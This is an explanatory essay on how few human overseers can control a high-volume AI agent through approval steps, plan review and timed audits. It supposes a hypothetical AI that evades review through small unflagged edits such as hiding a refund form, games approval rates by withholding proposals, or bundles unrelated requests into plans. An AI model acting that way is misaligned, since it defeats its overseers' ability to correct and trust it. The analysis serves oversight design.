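# Human feedback as a control channel over a powerful AI: how many overseers are needed and how often they must approve decisions

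## What human feedback to a powerful AI consists of

Human feedback is what people tell an AI system about its work, such as whether an action may go ahead, whether a result was good, or how a draft should have been different. Developers have used it for years to train models. When a model works for days without anyone working alongside it, feedback is also the main way the people it works for can keep its conduct in line with what they want. Whether a few people can do this, and how often they would need to respond, depends on the kind of system and on how their feedback can affect it.

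### Agents and the people around them

A chatbot returns text, and a bad answer does harm only if the person who reads it acts on it. The output of an *AI agent* takes effect without that person, by running a database query, editing a program, moving money or giving work to other agents. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe a loop in which the model picks a step, carries it out through a tool, observes the result and uses it to pick the next step. They call the software around the model the harness. It supplies the tools, the memory and the permissions, as well as any gate at which the model has to wait for human approval. Whether an AI waits for permission therefore depends partly on how somebody set up the harness. One firm may let a model pay invoices while another lets the same model only draft the payments.

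Agents now run for long stretches and in large numbers. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude finished the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem after working largely on its own for 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Two months later, Martin (2026) reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. If all 1,000 ran throughout, their combined running time equals about fourteen years of one person's working time. Software monitored the agents. An automatic classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline.

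Mathematics is unusually well suited to this because a proof checker either accepts a step or rejects it. Most work has no such checker, and agents working alone are much less reliable there. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that the company's agents complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models).

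A *principal* is a person whose aims the AI should serve. An *overseer* reads the AI's reports and approves, refuses or corrects its decisions. In a small group the same people usually fill both roles, but Zhu and Cai treat the roles as separate. They also distinguish both from the people whom the AI's actions affect, who may never have agreed to those actions.

Take an invented company that an AI runs for three principals, who are also its only overseers. The AI orders stock, sets prices, answers customers and haggles with suppliers, and in doing so it takes 10,000 actions a day. (This number, like every other number about the company, is made up.)

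### What goes up and what comes down

The AI periodically sends its principals a summary of what it has done. It also sends them a request before taking any action that they have reserved the right to approve. They reply with an approval, a refusal or a correction, such as "pay the supplier, but only once the goods have arrived".

These replies come at approval steps and periodic reviews. At an *approval step*, the AI must stop until an overseer says yes. In a *periodic review*, overseers inspect, at intervals, work the AI has already done. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) would class approval steps as "control", which acts before or during an action to prevent failures. They would class periodic reviews as "oversight", which mostly comes afterwards and looks for failures to correct. They add that oversight can prevent failures only with the help of control.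 For example, if the three principals discover at a review that the AI has overpaid a supplier for a month, they save no money until somebody blocks the next payment.

*Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the online reference work Arbital, describes the three usual arrangements. A system may run with no supervision, it may have a human *in* the loop and do what the human tells it to do, or it may have a human *on* the loop who watches and can override it. The example company uses all three, with humans in the loop at the approval steps, humans on the loop at the reviews, and full autonomy for everything that no one looks at. Christiano proposes a fourth arrangement, in which the AI seldom asks a human and otherwise acts on its prediction of the answer.

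### Stopping, correcting and training

A "no" from an overseer can do three quite different things, and talk of "human feedback" tends to blur them.

Human feedback can stop an action immediately. For example, if the harness holds a payment for approval and the overseer refuses it, the money stays in the account. This works even if nothing inside the AI changes.

Human feedback can also correct work in progress. The overseer adds a comment to the text the model reads before its next step, and this changes what the model does next. Zhu and Cai cite an early system, Reflexion, which kept written feedback on its failures and did better on later attempts without any change to its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Because this kind of correction leaves the weights unchanged, the AI goes back to its old behavior if it starts a new session without the written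 feedback.

An overseer's "no" can also help train the model. Developers collect many human judgments and adjust the weights so that the model produces more of what people approved, often using a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the ratings. Training can change what the AI tends to do everywhere, including in cases no overseer will see. A small firm that rents its AI from a developer may not have this option, because its refusals affect the weights only if the developer trains on them.

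Human feedback can stop an AI's actions even when training has failed to give it the intended aim. Suppose the three principals want steady profits and customers who come back, but the AI has come out of training with a slightly different aim, this quarter's revenue. On Monday it asks to raise the renewal price, without notice, for customers who haven't logged in for a year. On Tuesday it asks to move the cancellation button three menus deeper. An overseer refuses both requests, and the AI obeys each time. On Wednesday it rewords the refund page so that fewer people find the form. Nobody sees this change because it is too small to require approval. The refusals blocked the first two actions but did not change the AI's aim.

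An overseer who only counted how often this AI obeyed refusals would give it a perfect score. The AI's next proposals are better evidence of its aim, but still weak evidence, because an AI can learn which proposals its overseers reject and stop making them while keeping the same aim. Feedback can also change an AI's later behavior without undoing the harm it has already done. For example, training on a disastrous payment may make the AI more careful from then on, but it doesn't recover the money.

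### Where the channel narrows

The most obvious limit is how much the overseers can judge. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied a company that has handed much of its work to agents. By August 2026, the hours that agents worked in interactive sessions outnumbered employees' hours by six to one, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) points out that, in the same study, the agents spend more time waiting for human input than working. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, attributes 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions (not of all working time) to such waiting. Hochstein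 fairly notes that the study does not cover whether idle agents harm the business significantly. An idle agent may even be a good sign for oversight if it is idle because a person is thinking.

Overseers also have to understand what they read, which is harder than reading it. Manheim and Homewood hold that to detect failures, an overseer must understand what goes into the system and what comes out, how its parts interact and how it responds to change. They see a "veneer of human oversight" where a person's job is only to tick a box in a process that would run the same way regardless. Understanding gets harder as the AI gets better. If the AI in the example company justifies a contract with an analysis that none of the principals can follow, they can sign without understanding it, or refuse and give up whatever the contract would have earned, and either reply reflects little of their judgement.

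Human feedback is also slow. Christiano counts delay, along with the price of human time, as the standing drawback of putting people in the loop, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that present institutions assume "oversight at human speed" to be sufficient. At 10,000 actions a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, the example company's AI acts about seven times a minute. While one overseer spends ten minutes on a request, the AI takes about 70 other actions. If all three principals review requests during the same two hours each morning, a request that arrives just after they stop will wait 22 hours, during which the AI takes more than 9,000 actions. The AI can halt everything connected with the request, which is expensive, or continue as if the request will be approved, in which case a late refusal means undoing a lot of work.

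The last limit is how faithfully the AI's report reflects its work, because overseers judge the work only through the report. Even an honest report leaves out almost everything. A daily summary of 500 words has one word for every 20 actions, and the AI chooses what to include. Zhu and Cai conclude that a check on success has to use evidence from outside the model's own account. It should compare the state of the world with what the principal asked for, "rather than merely ask the same model whether it believes it succeeded". For the example company, that evidence might be the bank statement, the warehouse count or a call to a customer. Checking it takes up some of the few hours that the overseers have for judging requests.

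### The AI has to go along with it

Widening the channel would not be enough. Christiano writes on Arbital that "all approaches to oversight require the overseen system to 'go along with it'". A flexible system with a motive to cut people out would have many opportunities, because human involvement can already fail at many points, such as the line of communication, the overseer's grasp of the situation, or the code that acts on the overseer's judgement. A successful approach must therefore either make it impossible for the AI to cut people out or ensure that it has no motive to, and Christiano thinks the second is more likely.

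Developers also work on the first. The thousand agents Martin describes each ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, without internet access. The safety design combined this with the two kinds of monitoring because no single layer is enough to contain a team of agents. But a company's AI cannot be sealed off like this, since it has to pay people and write to them. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and their warning matters more the more the AI can reach.

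This is circular, because the principals use feedback to keep the AI's objectives tied to theirs, but feedback works only if those objectives already allow for it. The circularity is probably not fatal, since the AI can start with much less than full agreement with its principals. It needs to report honestly, stop when told to and leave the approval steps alone. People can still correct an AI that does those things, even if it puts too much weight on revenue. An AI with nearly perfect aims is less safe than it looks if it bypasses its overseers whenever it is confident, because nobody will find the remaining flaws in its aims.

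### How far 36 judgements a day go

Christiano predicted in a research proposal that as AI becomes more capable, human control of each decision would become "increasingly limiting and expensive" (reproduced in Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*). We can use the example company to show how limiting it would be.

Of the AI's 10,000 actions a day, 200 are *consequential*, meaning that they commit money, change a contract or materially affect a person. Five of those 200 are also *irreversible*: nobody could undo their effects at acceptable cost. Each of the three principals gives the company two hours a day, and an informed judgement takes ten minutes. That makes 12 judgements per person and

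3 × 120 minutes ÷ 10 minutes = 36 judgements a day

for the three together. The sum is generous. It assumes that one overseer is enough for each case and that reading the summaries takes no time at all.

If the three overseers spread their 36 judgements over everything the AI does, they cover 0.36 percent of its actions. If they judge only consequential actions, they cover 18 percent of those. If they judge the irreversible actions first, they cover all five and have 31 judgements left for whatever else the principals want to look into. The same amount of work can therefore give them almost no control or complete coverage of the decisions they could never reverse, depending on which actions they judge. The company would need 17 overseers to judge all 200 consequential actions and 834 to judge every action. If the AI's output doubles next year, the three overseers can still make only 36 judgements,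 so the first two percentages halve.

Something like the third allocation already exists. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Outsiders can still see little of how well such arrangements work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things that the public should be able to track, including the quality of oversight over agents' actions.

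These figures make the questions of number and frequency exact. If each overseer can make 12 informed judgements a day, how many overseers are needed to keep the harm that gets through at a level the principals can accept, and how much does each additional overseer help? What share of the AI's actions should wait for approval, and how many hours or actions may pass between periodic reviews? Any answer must cover the AI's objectives as well as the actions that overseers refuse, because the AI must keep pursuing what its three principals want in the 9,964 actions a day that none of them has judged.

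## Deciding which decisions need approval and how much initiative to leave the AI

With 36 judgements a day, the example company's principals can easily review the five irreversible actions. They still have to decide how to handle the other 195 consequential actions, and whether to judge individual actions, whole plans or finished results. Requiring more approvals has drawbacks, because work stops while the AI waits, and an AI whose proposals are often rejected may stop suggesting things its principals would have liked.

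### Stakes and reversibility

An approval step is worth having when it prevents more loss than the interruption costs. Suppose an action has a probability p of being wrong, a wrong one costs L, and an overseer who looks at it catches the mistake with probability k. Asking then saves p × k × L on average. If the overseer's ten minutes and the delay together cost $50, p is 2 percent and k is one half, the AI should ask only when L is above $5,000. (These numbers are invented too.)

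Reversibility matters because L is only the loss that remains after repair. A wrong price on the website loses the company money only until somebody corrects it, whereas money paid to a fraudulent supplier is usually gone. So the AI might need approval for one $20,000 action and not for another. It is also easy to overestimate k. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which human reviewers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. At that rate, the threshold rises from $5,000 to about $18,400.

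In May 2026, an international group of researchers, developers and officials met in Singapore and later set out principles for managing AI agents. Because nobody can approve every action of an agent that takes thousands, their principle on human oversight calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. The requirements can loosen as an agent proves reliable. The Singapore government's framework for agents lists four triggers for approval: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behavior and limits that the user has set. The last two can catch actions that look harmless one at a time.

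Most people would agree that approval should match risk, but it is harder to decide which actions need a person's approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now has an "auto mode" that replaces most requests for human permission with an automated reviewer, a model that checks another model's actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes the exceptions that users at three firms make. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, still reads Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. An engineer at Gusto checks each step by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. These are customer stories on the vendor's own site, so they are weak evidence that these are the right exceptions. But the exceptions make sense, because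 nobody can unsend a message and a mistake in a live system may reach customers before anyone can fix it.

People in experiments make similar distinctions. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) were happy to leave routine steps on websites to an agent, but not payments, because they feared it would overspend. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) found that people often want control even when they trust the AI. Across 392 trials, participants chose to verify the AI's work in 58.7 percent, rejected its help in 29.1 percent and delegated fully in 12.2 percent. They kept control in 79.3 percent of the trials in which they rated their trust as high. If principals reserved every decision they wanted to be asked about, they would therefore probably reserve far more than they could judge.

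They can save some of that work by making actions reversible. The journalist Timothy Lee points out in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* that software firms already do this with human programmers. The firms track every change so they can undo it, and they release new code to perhaps one percent of users first. The example company could try a new price on one percent of its customers for a day, or hold outgoing payments for an hour. The AI can then go ahead without asking, and a mistake does much less harm.

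### Schulman's leash

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a stricter rule in his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Schulman, 2023). He expects that even if AIs do basically what we intend, companies run by AIs will operate much faster than companies run by people, and economic pressure will hand AIs more and more decisions. He proposes a "leash" that requires the AI to ask a human for approval before any consequential action. The human must understand the reasons for the action, its benefits and its drawbacks, not just press "Okay". The AI might have to teach the person the background first, and even quiz them to check that they understood it.

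He uses "consequential" to mean something like a transaction of sufficiently high value, or an action that significantly affects a person, such as firing someone. He also thinks developers could start right away, because an assistant that asks before it spends money or gives a password to another site is already useful against fraud.

Schulman admits that "leash" is slightly the wrong word, because the model holds the leash. A firm can program its harness to stop every payment above $5,000, but it cannot list in advance every action that might seriously affect someone. A capable model may recognize one that the list omits, but it also decides when it needs approval. The computer scientist Changkun reports in a blog post that, in one framework for layered oversight, requests for review often arose where the agent was highly confident and the rest of the system assessed the risk differently.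 An agent's own sense of risk is therefore a poor sole basis for deciding what gets reviewed. It seems best to have the harness stop the actions people can list and to ask the AI to add to the list.

The check on understanding is the most distinctive part of the proposal, and it also takes the most time. Suppose teaching and questions add ten minutes to each ten-minute judgement. The company's 200 consequential actions a day would then take 4,000 minutes to review, but its overseers have only 360, enough for 18 actions. A pass also proves little if the AI wrote both the lesson and the quiz, because an overseer who has perfectly learned a false account of a contract will get full marks. A better quiz would include questions about what would make the deal a mistake and who would lose by it. It would also require the overseer to check at least one answer against something other than the AI's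 account, such as the supplier's own price list.

Schulman himself called the idea "deeply flawed". He expects strong pressure to drop it because it slows everything down. His most serious concern is that regulators, once involved, would feel pressure to stop AIs from doing things they should be able to do. His example is the New York subway, which still has conductors because, he says, their union lobbied for them. He fears that every occupation would seek similar protection and that much of the benefit of AI would disappear. This is a stronger objection to a law than to three principals who write their own list and can quickly shorten it. But lists inside firms tend to grow too, because managers look responsible when they add an approval step after an accident and get blamed for the next accident if they have removed one.

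### Single actions, plans and finished results

An overseer of the example company can approve a single action ("pay this invoice"), a plan ("get samples from three suppliers, test them, then drop the most expensive") or a finished result, such as a contract ready to sign. If each approval covers more, the company needs fewer of them, but more can go wrong between approvals.

Approving each action separately gives the finest control in theory, but a single action is often hard to understand by itself. When Claude Code asked Lee for permission to run a command, he often did not know what the agent was trying to do or why, and he soon gave it blanket permission for many common commands. A complete list of actions doesn't solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who checked an agent's work from a long,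 detailed display of its actions missed small errors with large effects.

An overseer who reviews a finished result can see whether the pieces fit together and can test the whole. But any harm the AI did along the way has already happened, and the overseer may run tests instead of thinking the work through, which can look like careful review to an observer. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) planted defects in coding tasks and examined whether people working with an agent found them. One participant ran the available tests and, when they passed, "assumed the solution was correct". Another asked the agent to write tests, then ran them. Some produced output that exposed a defect but misread it.

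Having people approve plans is the obvious compromise, and two experiments are relevant to it. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four strategies, which varied how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies were much less effective at helping people stop a problematic action once it was visible. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether the risky moment seemed to call for judgement. The study is too small to establish how large these effects are, and no strategy was best on every subjective measure.

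*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 248 participants. An agent wrote a plan for an everyday task and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each step, some could do both, and some could do neither. Each participant worked on six tasks, three with a flawed plan and three with a correct one. The table gives the share of correct outcomes for three of the tasks and the average for all six.

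| Task | AI alone | User checks steps | User edits plan | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

On average, human involvement made little difference, because it helped in some tasks and hurt in others. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the software could take only one action per step, so it skipped the second transaction. Only people who could edit the plan could fix this, and about one in eight got the right result. The alarm plan was already perfect, and editing made it worse. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people could correct this only if they were checking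 the steps.

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who could not edit the flawed plans, 79 to 97 percent said yes, depending on the task and group. The plans were neatly numbered and covered most of what the task asked for. One participant found planning hard and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

These percentages probably don't carry over to current agents. The study ran its agent in a simulation on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very weak model by today's standards, and the participants were online workers handling a fictional bank account that wasn't their own. The flaw in the currency plan broke a formatting rule explained in the study's tutorial, which is very different from a bad business decision. Participants also couldn't return to the plan once execution had begun. I expect the pattern to last longer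 than the percentages, since a better model writes more convincing plans whether or not they are right.

Chen and colleagues' results favor reviewing the plan, while He and colleagues conclude that checking the steps helps more consistently than editing the plan. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Chen and colleagues counted problematic actions and He and colleagues counted correct outcomes. Reviewing a plan changes what the AI sets out to do, while checking steps catches errors in carrying out a good plan. An overseer can do some of both by approving the plan and then stopping the AI just before any irreversible step. Changkun cites a study in which confirmation at such points cut task completion time by 13.54 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred it to confirming everything or confirming only at the end.

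Watching every step in between can divide an overseer's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, people who supervised an agent fell for manipulative website designs less often in 14 of 16 tasks. But the screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and people had to follow both.

### How much an answer tells the AI

Besides stopping an action or letting it through, an answer gives the AI evidence about what its overseers want. An answer that the AI could have predicted gives it almost none. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents but only 3 percent of its requests for permission to do something specific. Information theory measures the average surprise in a yes-or-no answer in bits. If overseers refuse with probability q, the answer carries

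H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. This comes to about 0.96 bits for a plan and 0.19 for a permission prompt. The most a yes-or-no answer can carry is 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely. If the example company's overseers refused at these rates, 36 answers about plans would carry about 35 bits a day and 36 answers about prompts would carry 7.

Both figures are upper estimates because they treat every plan as equally likely to fail, whereas an AI that can tell its weak plans from its strong ones can better predict the answers. Most permission prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that should be approved, and "no" to a plan may only mean "keep working on it", so the gap between 39 and 3 percent doesn't show that people review plans better.

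More importantly, bits about answers are not bits about goals. An overseer who rejected plans by rolling dice, 39 percent of the time, would still produce 0.96 bits per answer, and the AI would learn nothing about what the company wants. The information that an answer A carries about a goal G is

I(A; G) = H(A) − H(A | G)

where the last term is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the AI knew the goal. Tiredness, haste and misunderstanding all add to that term. Suppose half of the AI's plans fit the principals' goals and the overseers' answers are right eight times out of ten. Each answer then carries a full bit, but only 0.28 bits of it concern whether the plan fits.

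Even after a careful refusal, the AI has to guess the reason. Suppose it proposes opening a second warehouse and an overseer refuses. The rent may be too high, the timing may be bad, the overseer may distrust the landlord, or the principals may not want a bigger company at all. If these four explanations are equally likely, the AI needs two more bits of information to tell them apart, and getting them could take several more proposals. The overseer could instead write, "We don't want to grow beyond what the three of us can supervise." That explanation would also rule out a foreign branch or a merger, which the AI might otherwise have proposed later.

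A one-sentence written reason can, in principle, carry dozens of bits, since Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter. Many of those bits reflect only the choice of words, and people sometimes give a respectable reason instead of the real one. A written reason is still usually worth the extra half minute, especially when the overseer has already spent ten minutes reaching the answer.

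### What control costs in initiative

Economists studied the drawbacks of close supervision long before AI agents existed. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over the decision (real authority). A boss who signs a proposal without knowing anything about it has formal authority but not real authority.

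In their model, a principal and an agent can choose one of several projects or do nothing, and doing nothing gives both a payoff of zero. At first neither knows the projects' payoffs, and some projects are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The principal gets B from the principal's favorite project, and the agent gets b from the agent's favorite. Their interests partly overlap, so the principal gets αB from the agent's favorite and the agent gets βb from the principal's, where α and β lie between 0 and 1.

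Both can investigate. The agent learns what the projects pay with probability e, at a cost g_A(e) that rises more and more steeply. The principal learns with probability E, at a cost g_P(E). A principal who has learned the payoffs picks their own favorite. One who hasn't accepts the agent's proposal, if the agent has found one. Their expected payoffs are therefore

principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

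agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

The agent chooses e to maximize the second line, which means working until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in:

(1 − E)b = g_A′(e)

The left side is the agent's gain from extra effort. It earns b for finding its favorite project, but only when the principal is uninformed and doesn't overrule it. The right side is the cost of that effort. When the principal investigates more, E goes up and the left side shrinks. Since each further unit of effort costs more than the last, the agent cuts back until the two sides match again. It does so even if it doesn't resent the supervision, because its work is rewarded less often.

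Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Let g_A(e) be e²/2 and b be 0.8, so that e = 0.8(1 − E), and let B be 100 and α be 0.9. If the principal never investigates, the agent finds its project 80 percent of the time and the principal gets 72. If E is 0.3, the agent's success rate falls to 56 percent and the principal gets about 65, even before subtracting the cost of investigating. The principal would have got about 80 if the agent had kept up its effort. When E is 0.8, the principal gets about 83, because it then finds most of the good projects alone. Three people who supervise 10,000 actions a day will never reach that level of supervision. Aghion and Tirole list overload among the things that give subordinates real authority, and by that standard the AI in the example company has a great deal of real authority, whatever its permissions are.

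An AI doesn't fit this model neatly, because it has no effort to save. Computing costs money, but the principals pay for it and can tell the AI to keep looking. If g_A is zero, the agent gains from extra investigation whenever E is below 1. It should then investigate everything however closely people watch, so the original reason for lower initiative no longer applies.

Training could lead an AI to withhold proposals that its overseers would probably approve. Suppose a developer gives the AI a reward r for each approved proposal, a penalty c for each refused one, and nothing for staying silent. An AI that has learned to maximize this score makes a proposal only if the chance of approval is above c/(r + c). With equal reward and penalty, that threshold is 50 percent. If the penalty is three times the reward, the threshold is 75 percent, and the AI would withhold a typical Claude Code plan,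 which has a 61 percent chance of approval. This is a prediction from the incentive, not an experimental finding. The failure would be easy to miss because the approval rate would go up, and the principals might well conclude that the AI had come to understand them. Developers can reduce the risk by making the penalty for a refused proposal no larger than needed to account for the time overseers spend reading it, and by reserving larger penalties for harmful actions that the AI takes without asking.

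The model also assumes that α is above zero, meaning that the agent's ideas are worth something to the principal. If an AI's aims have drifted far enough from those of its principals, α could be negative, and they would prefer it to take less initiative. Until they know which kind of AI they have, they can let it propose freely but restrict what it does, because a bad action can do much more harm than the time lost reading a bad proposal.

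So far, the measurable drawback of requiring approval is mostly waiting. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. One of Nuro's agents, working toward a clear numerical target, ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three sets of code changes for review in the morning. Anthropic found that auto mode users on its business plans submit about 25 percent more sets of changes. This is a correlation, and the keenest engineers may have switched first. Submitting more changes also doesn't necessarily mean producing more value.

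### Whether competition will force people out

Schulman's first worry is that firms will drop human oversight because it slows them down. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors gave a broader warning in 2024, that organizations might have to "cut back on expensive human verification of AI decisions" or lose to rivals that did. On this view, the example company's principals could set sensible approval rules and still go bankrupt.

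In Understanding AI, Lee replies that this is a false choice. Organizations have always delegated work to people who might pursue their own ends, and they have ways to limit the damage. They give an employee access only to what the job requires. For large decisions, someone writes a proposal and others review it before anyone carries it out. Lee adds that many banks and hospitals could already move much faster with less review, but choose not to because the harm from a serious mistake would outweigh the benefit of speed. Carrying out a plan also usually takes as long as the physical work requires. If an AI draws up a factory in five minutes and the factory takes a year to build, a month of review adds relatively little delay. And however clever the AI is, a chief executive may not realize until she sees the blueprint that she forgot to mention something important.

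A reader commenting below the article points out the weak point, which is that restricted access works only if the AI can't break out of the restrictions, and human approval works only if the AI can't talk people into approving. Lee says he doesn't really believe in superintelligence. Someone who does can accept everything he says about banks and still think his methods will fail when they matter most.

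The evidence on the narrower question of competition is mixed. The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers at Google review the AI-generated code, even though its share of new code has tripled since October 2024. In *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Faisal (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, says AI that helps improve its successors has sped up the lab's releases, and that humans will keep oversight of the process. His promise deserves only modest weight because it comes from a company in the middle of a race. Meanwhile, Anthropic has made auto mode the default on most of its plans, and routine permission prompts have largely disappeared.

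But the first approvals to be dropped were ones that people gave 97 percent of the time, often without much thought, and in Anthropic's tests the automated reviewer caught more than the people had. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Competition seems to remove approval first where it is slow and catches little, so losing it there does little harm. Bengio and Hinton's worry is stronger where speed wins business and a mistake is expensive. If rival firms' AIs answer a supplier's offer within seconds, a company that takes until the next morning will lose some good contracts. The company can keep the decision with its principals by having them approve terms in advance, such as a maximum price and a contract length, and letting the AI sign anything within those terms.

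### Sorting the company's 10,000 actions

The principals can now divide up the AI's day. They apply Schulman's full rule only to the five irreversible actions, and allow 20 minutes for each so that the overseer has time to learn the background and answer questions. They group the 195 reversible but consequential actions into 13 plans of 15 actions each, and allow 15 minutes per plan. The AI takes the remaining 9,800 actions alone. (All of these numbers are invented.)

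| Kind of action | Number a day | What the AI must do | Overseers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 5 | Wait for an overseer who has shown that they understand the action | 100 minutes |
| Consequential but reversible | 195, in 13 plans | Wait for approval of the plan, then carry it out | 195 minutes |
| All others | 9,800 | Act within fixed limits and keep a record | None beforehand |

This takes 295 of the overseers' 360 minutes. Every consequential action now falls under some approval, whereas approving actions one at a time would have covered 18 percent of them, but an overseer spends an average of only one minute on each action in a plan. That is reasonable if the 15 actions are closely related, but close to worthless if the AI has bundled unrelated requests to get them approved.

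The scheme depends heavily on accurate sorting. If the software wrongly flags just 1 percent of the 9,800 minor actions as consequential, the overseers get 98 extra requests a day. At ten minutes each, these would take more than 16 hours, but the overseers have only 65 minutes to spare. Even an error rate of 0.1 percent would take about 98 minutes. Classing an irreversible action as minor is a rarer error but a worse one. The company takes 1,825 irreversible actions a year, and if the software misses 2 percent of them, about 36 go ahead without anyone's approval. So when the AI is unsure how to class an action, it should first look for a version that the company can undo, such as a trial order or a delayed payment, and ask for approval only if there isn't one.

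Minor actions can also add up. The AI that reworded the refund page so that fewer customers found the form took no single action that would count as consequential. The principals can deal with some of this by limiting totals as well as single actions. For example, the harness could stop the AI once its price changes for any product add up to 3 percent in a month. It could also treat every edit to the refund and cancellation pages as consequential, however small. The principals won't think of every such case in advance, so their remaining 65 minutes are best spent looking through the 9,800 actions that nobody approved.

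## Setting the time between reviews

After handling approvals, the example company's overseers have 65 minutes a day left to review the 9,800 actions that nobody approved. They can do a short review every day or save up the time for a longer one every few days. The longer they wait, the more damage a fault does before anyone finds it, but every review involves some overhead.

Many firms have kept the interval between reviews very short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analyzed 86 systems in live or pilot use. Among the 60 systems for which respondents reported how far the agent runs by itself, 68 percent run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47 percent run for fewer than five. Developers said in interviews that they set these limits on purpose, partly because the agents planned unpredictably.

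The example company's AI would reach a ten-step limit in less than a minute and a half, so it would have to stop 1,000 times a day. The survey counted steps but didn't measure how carefully people reviewed them, and its answers date from 2025, before agents ran for days on a single proof. It shows that firms were cautious, but the interval for an AI that takes thousands of actions has to be worked out another way.

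### The cheapest interval

Suppose a review costs c, new faults arise at random at an average rate of λ a day, and each fault costs h a day until a review finds it. If the overseers review every τ days, they spend c/τ a day on reviews. A fault is equally likely to start at any point between two reviews, so it lasts τ/2 days on average. The total daily cost is therefore

c/τ + λhτ/2

A longer interval shrinks the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which happens at

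τ = √(2c/λh)

Say a review takes three hours of an overseer's time, worth $600. The AI develops a new fault every ten days (λ = 0.1), such as a discount that goes to the wrong customers, and each fault costs $1,000 a day. (These numbers are invented, like all the company's numbers.) The best interval is √12, or about 3.5 days, for a total cost of $346 a day. Daily reviews would bring the total to $650 a day and weekly ones to $436.

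Nobody will know λ and h precisely, but the result is not very sensitive to errors in them. If overseers misjudge the fault rate by a factor of four, their interval is wrong by a factor of two, and the total loss from reviews and faults is 25 percent higher than necessary. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) derive a square-root formula of the same form for an agent whose quality drifts gradually. They trace the reasoning to 1956 work on control charts, which factories use to decide how often to sample their output.

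The formula assumes that a review finds every fault. If a review instead finds each fault with probability k, a missed fault lasts at least another full interval, and the average fault lasts τ(1/k − 1/2) days. When k is one half, the average fault lasts 1.5 intervals, compared with 0.5 when reviews find every fault. The best interval then falls to two days, and the daily cost rises to $600.

It also assumes that someone repairs the fault immediately. If repairs take r days, the company loses another λhr a day, and changing the review interval won't reduce that loss. At the firm Zhang and Esposito studied, evaluation results arrived about every two weeks for five months, but engineers changed the live agent only three times. More frequent evaluations would probably have helped little there.

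### Harm that a later review cannot undo

So far we have assumed that harm continues until someone stops it. Suppose instead that a fault does all its damage at once, as when the AI wires $50,000 to a fraudulent supplier. If L is the loss, the daily cost becomes c/τ + λL. The second term no longer depends on τ, so the cheapest policy is never to review. A review might still prevent the next such payment, but it can't recover the first, so irreversible actions need approval beforehand, however short the interval between reviews.

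Many actions can be reversed only for a limited time. If the bank can recall a payment for one day and reviews come every 3.5 days, the overseers find 29 percent of bad payments in time to recall them. To catch the rest, they can review at least daily, or the company can hold each payment until the next review, which is usually cheaper.

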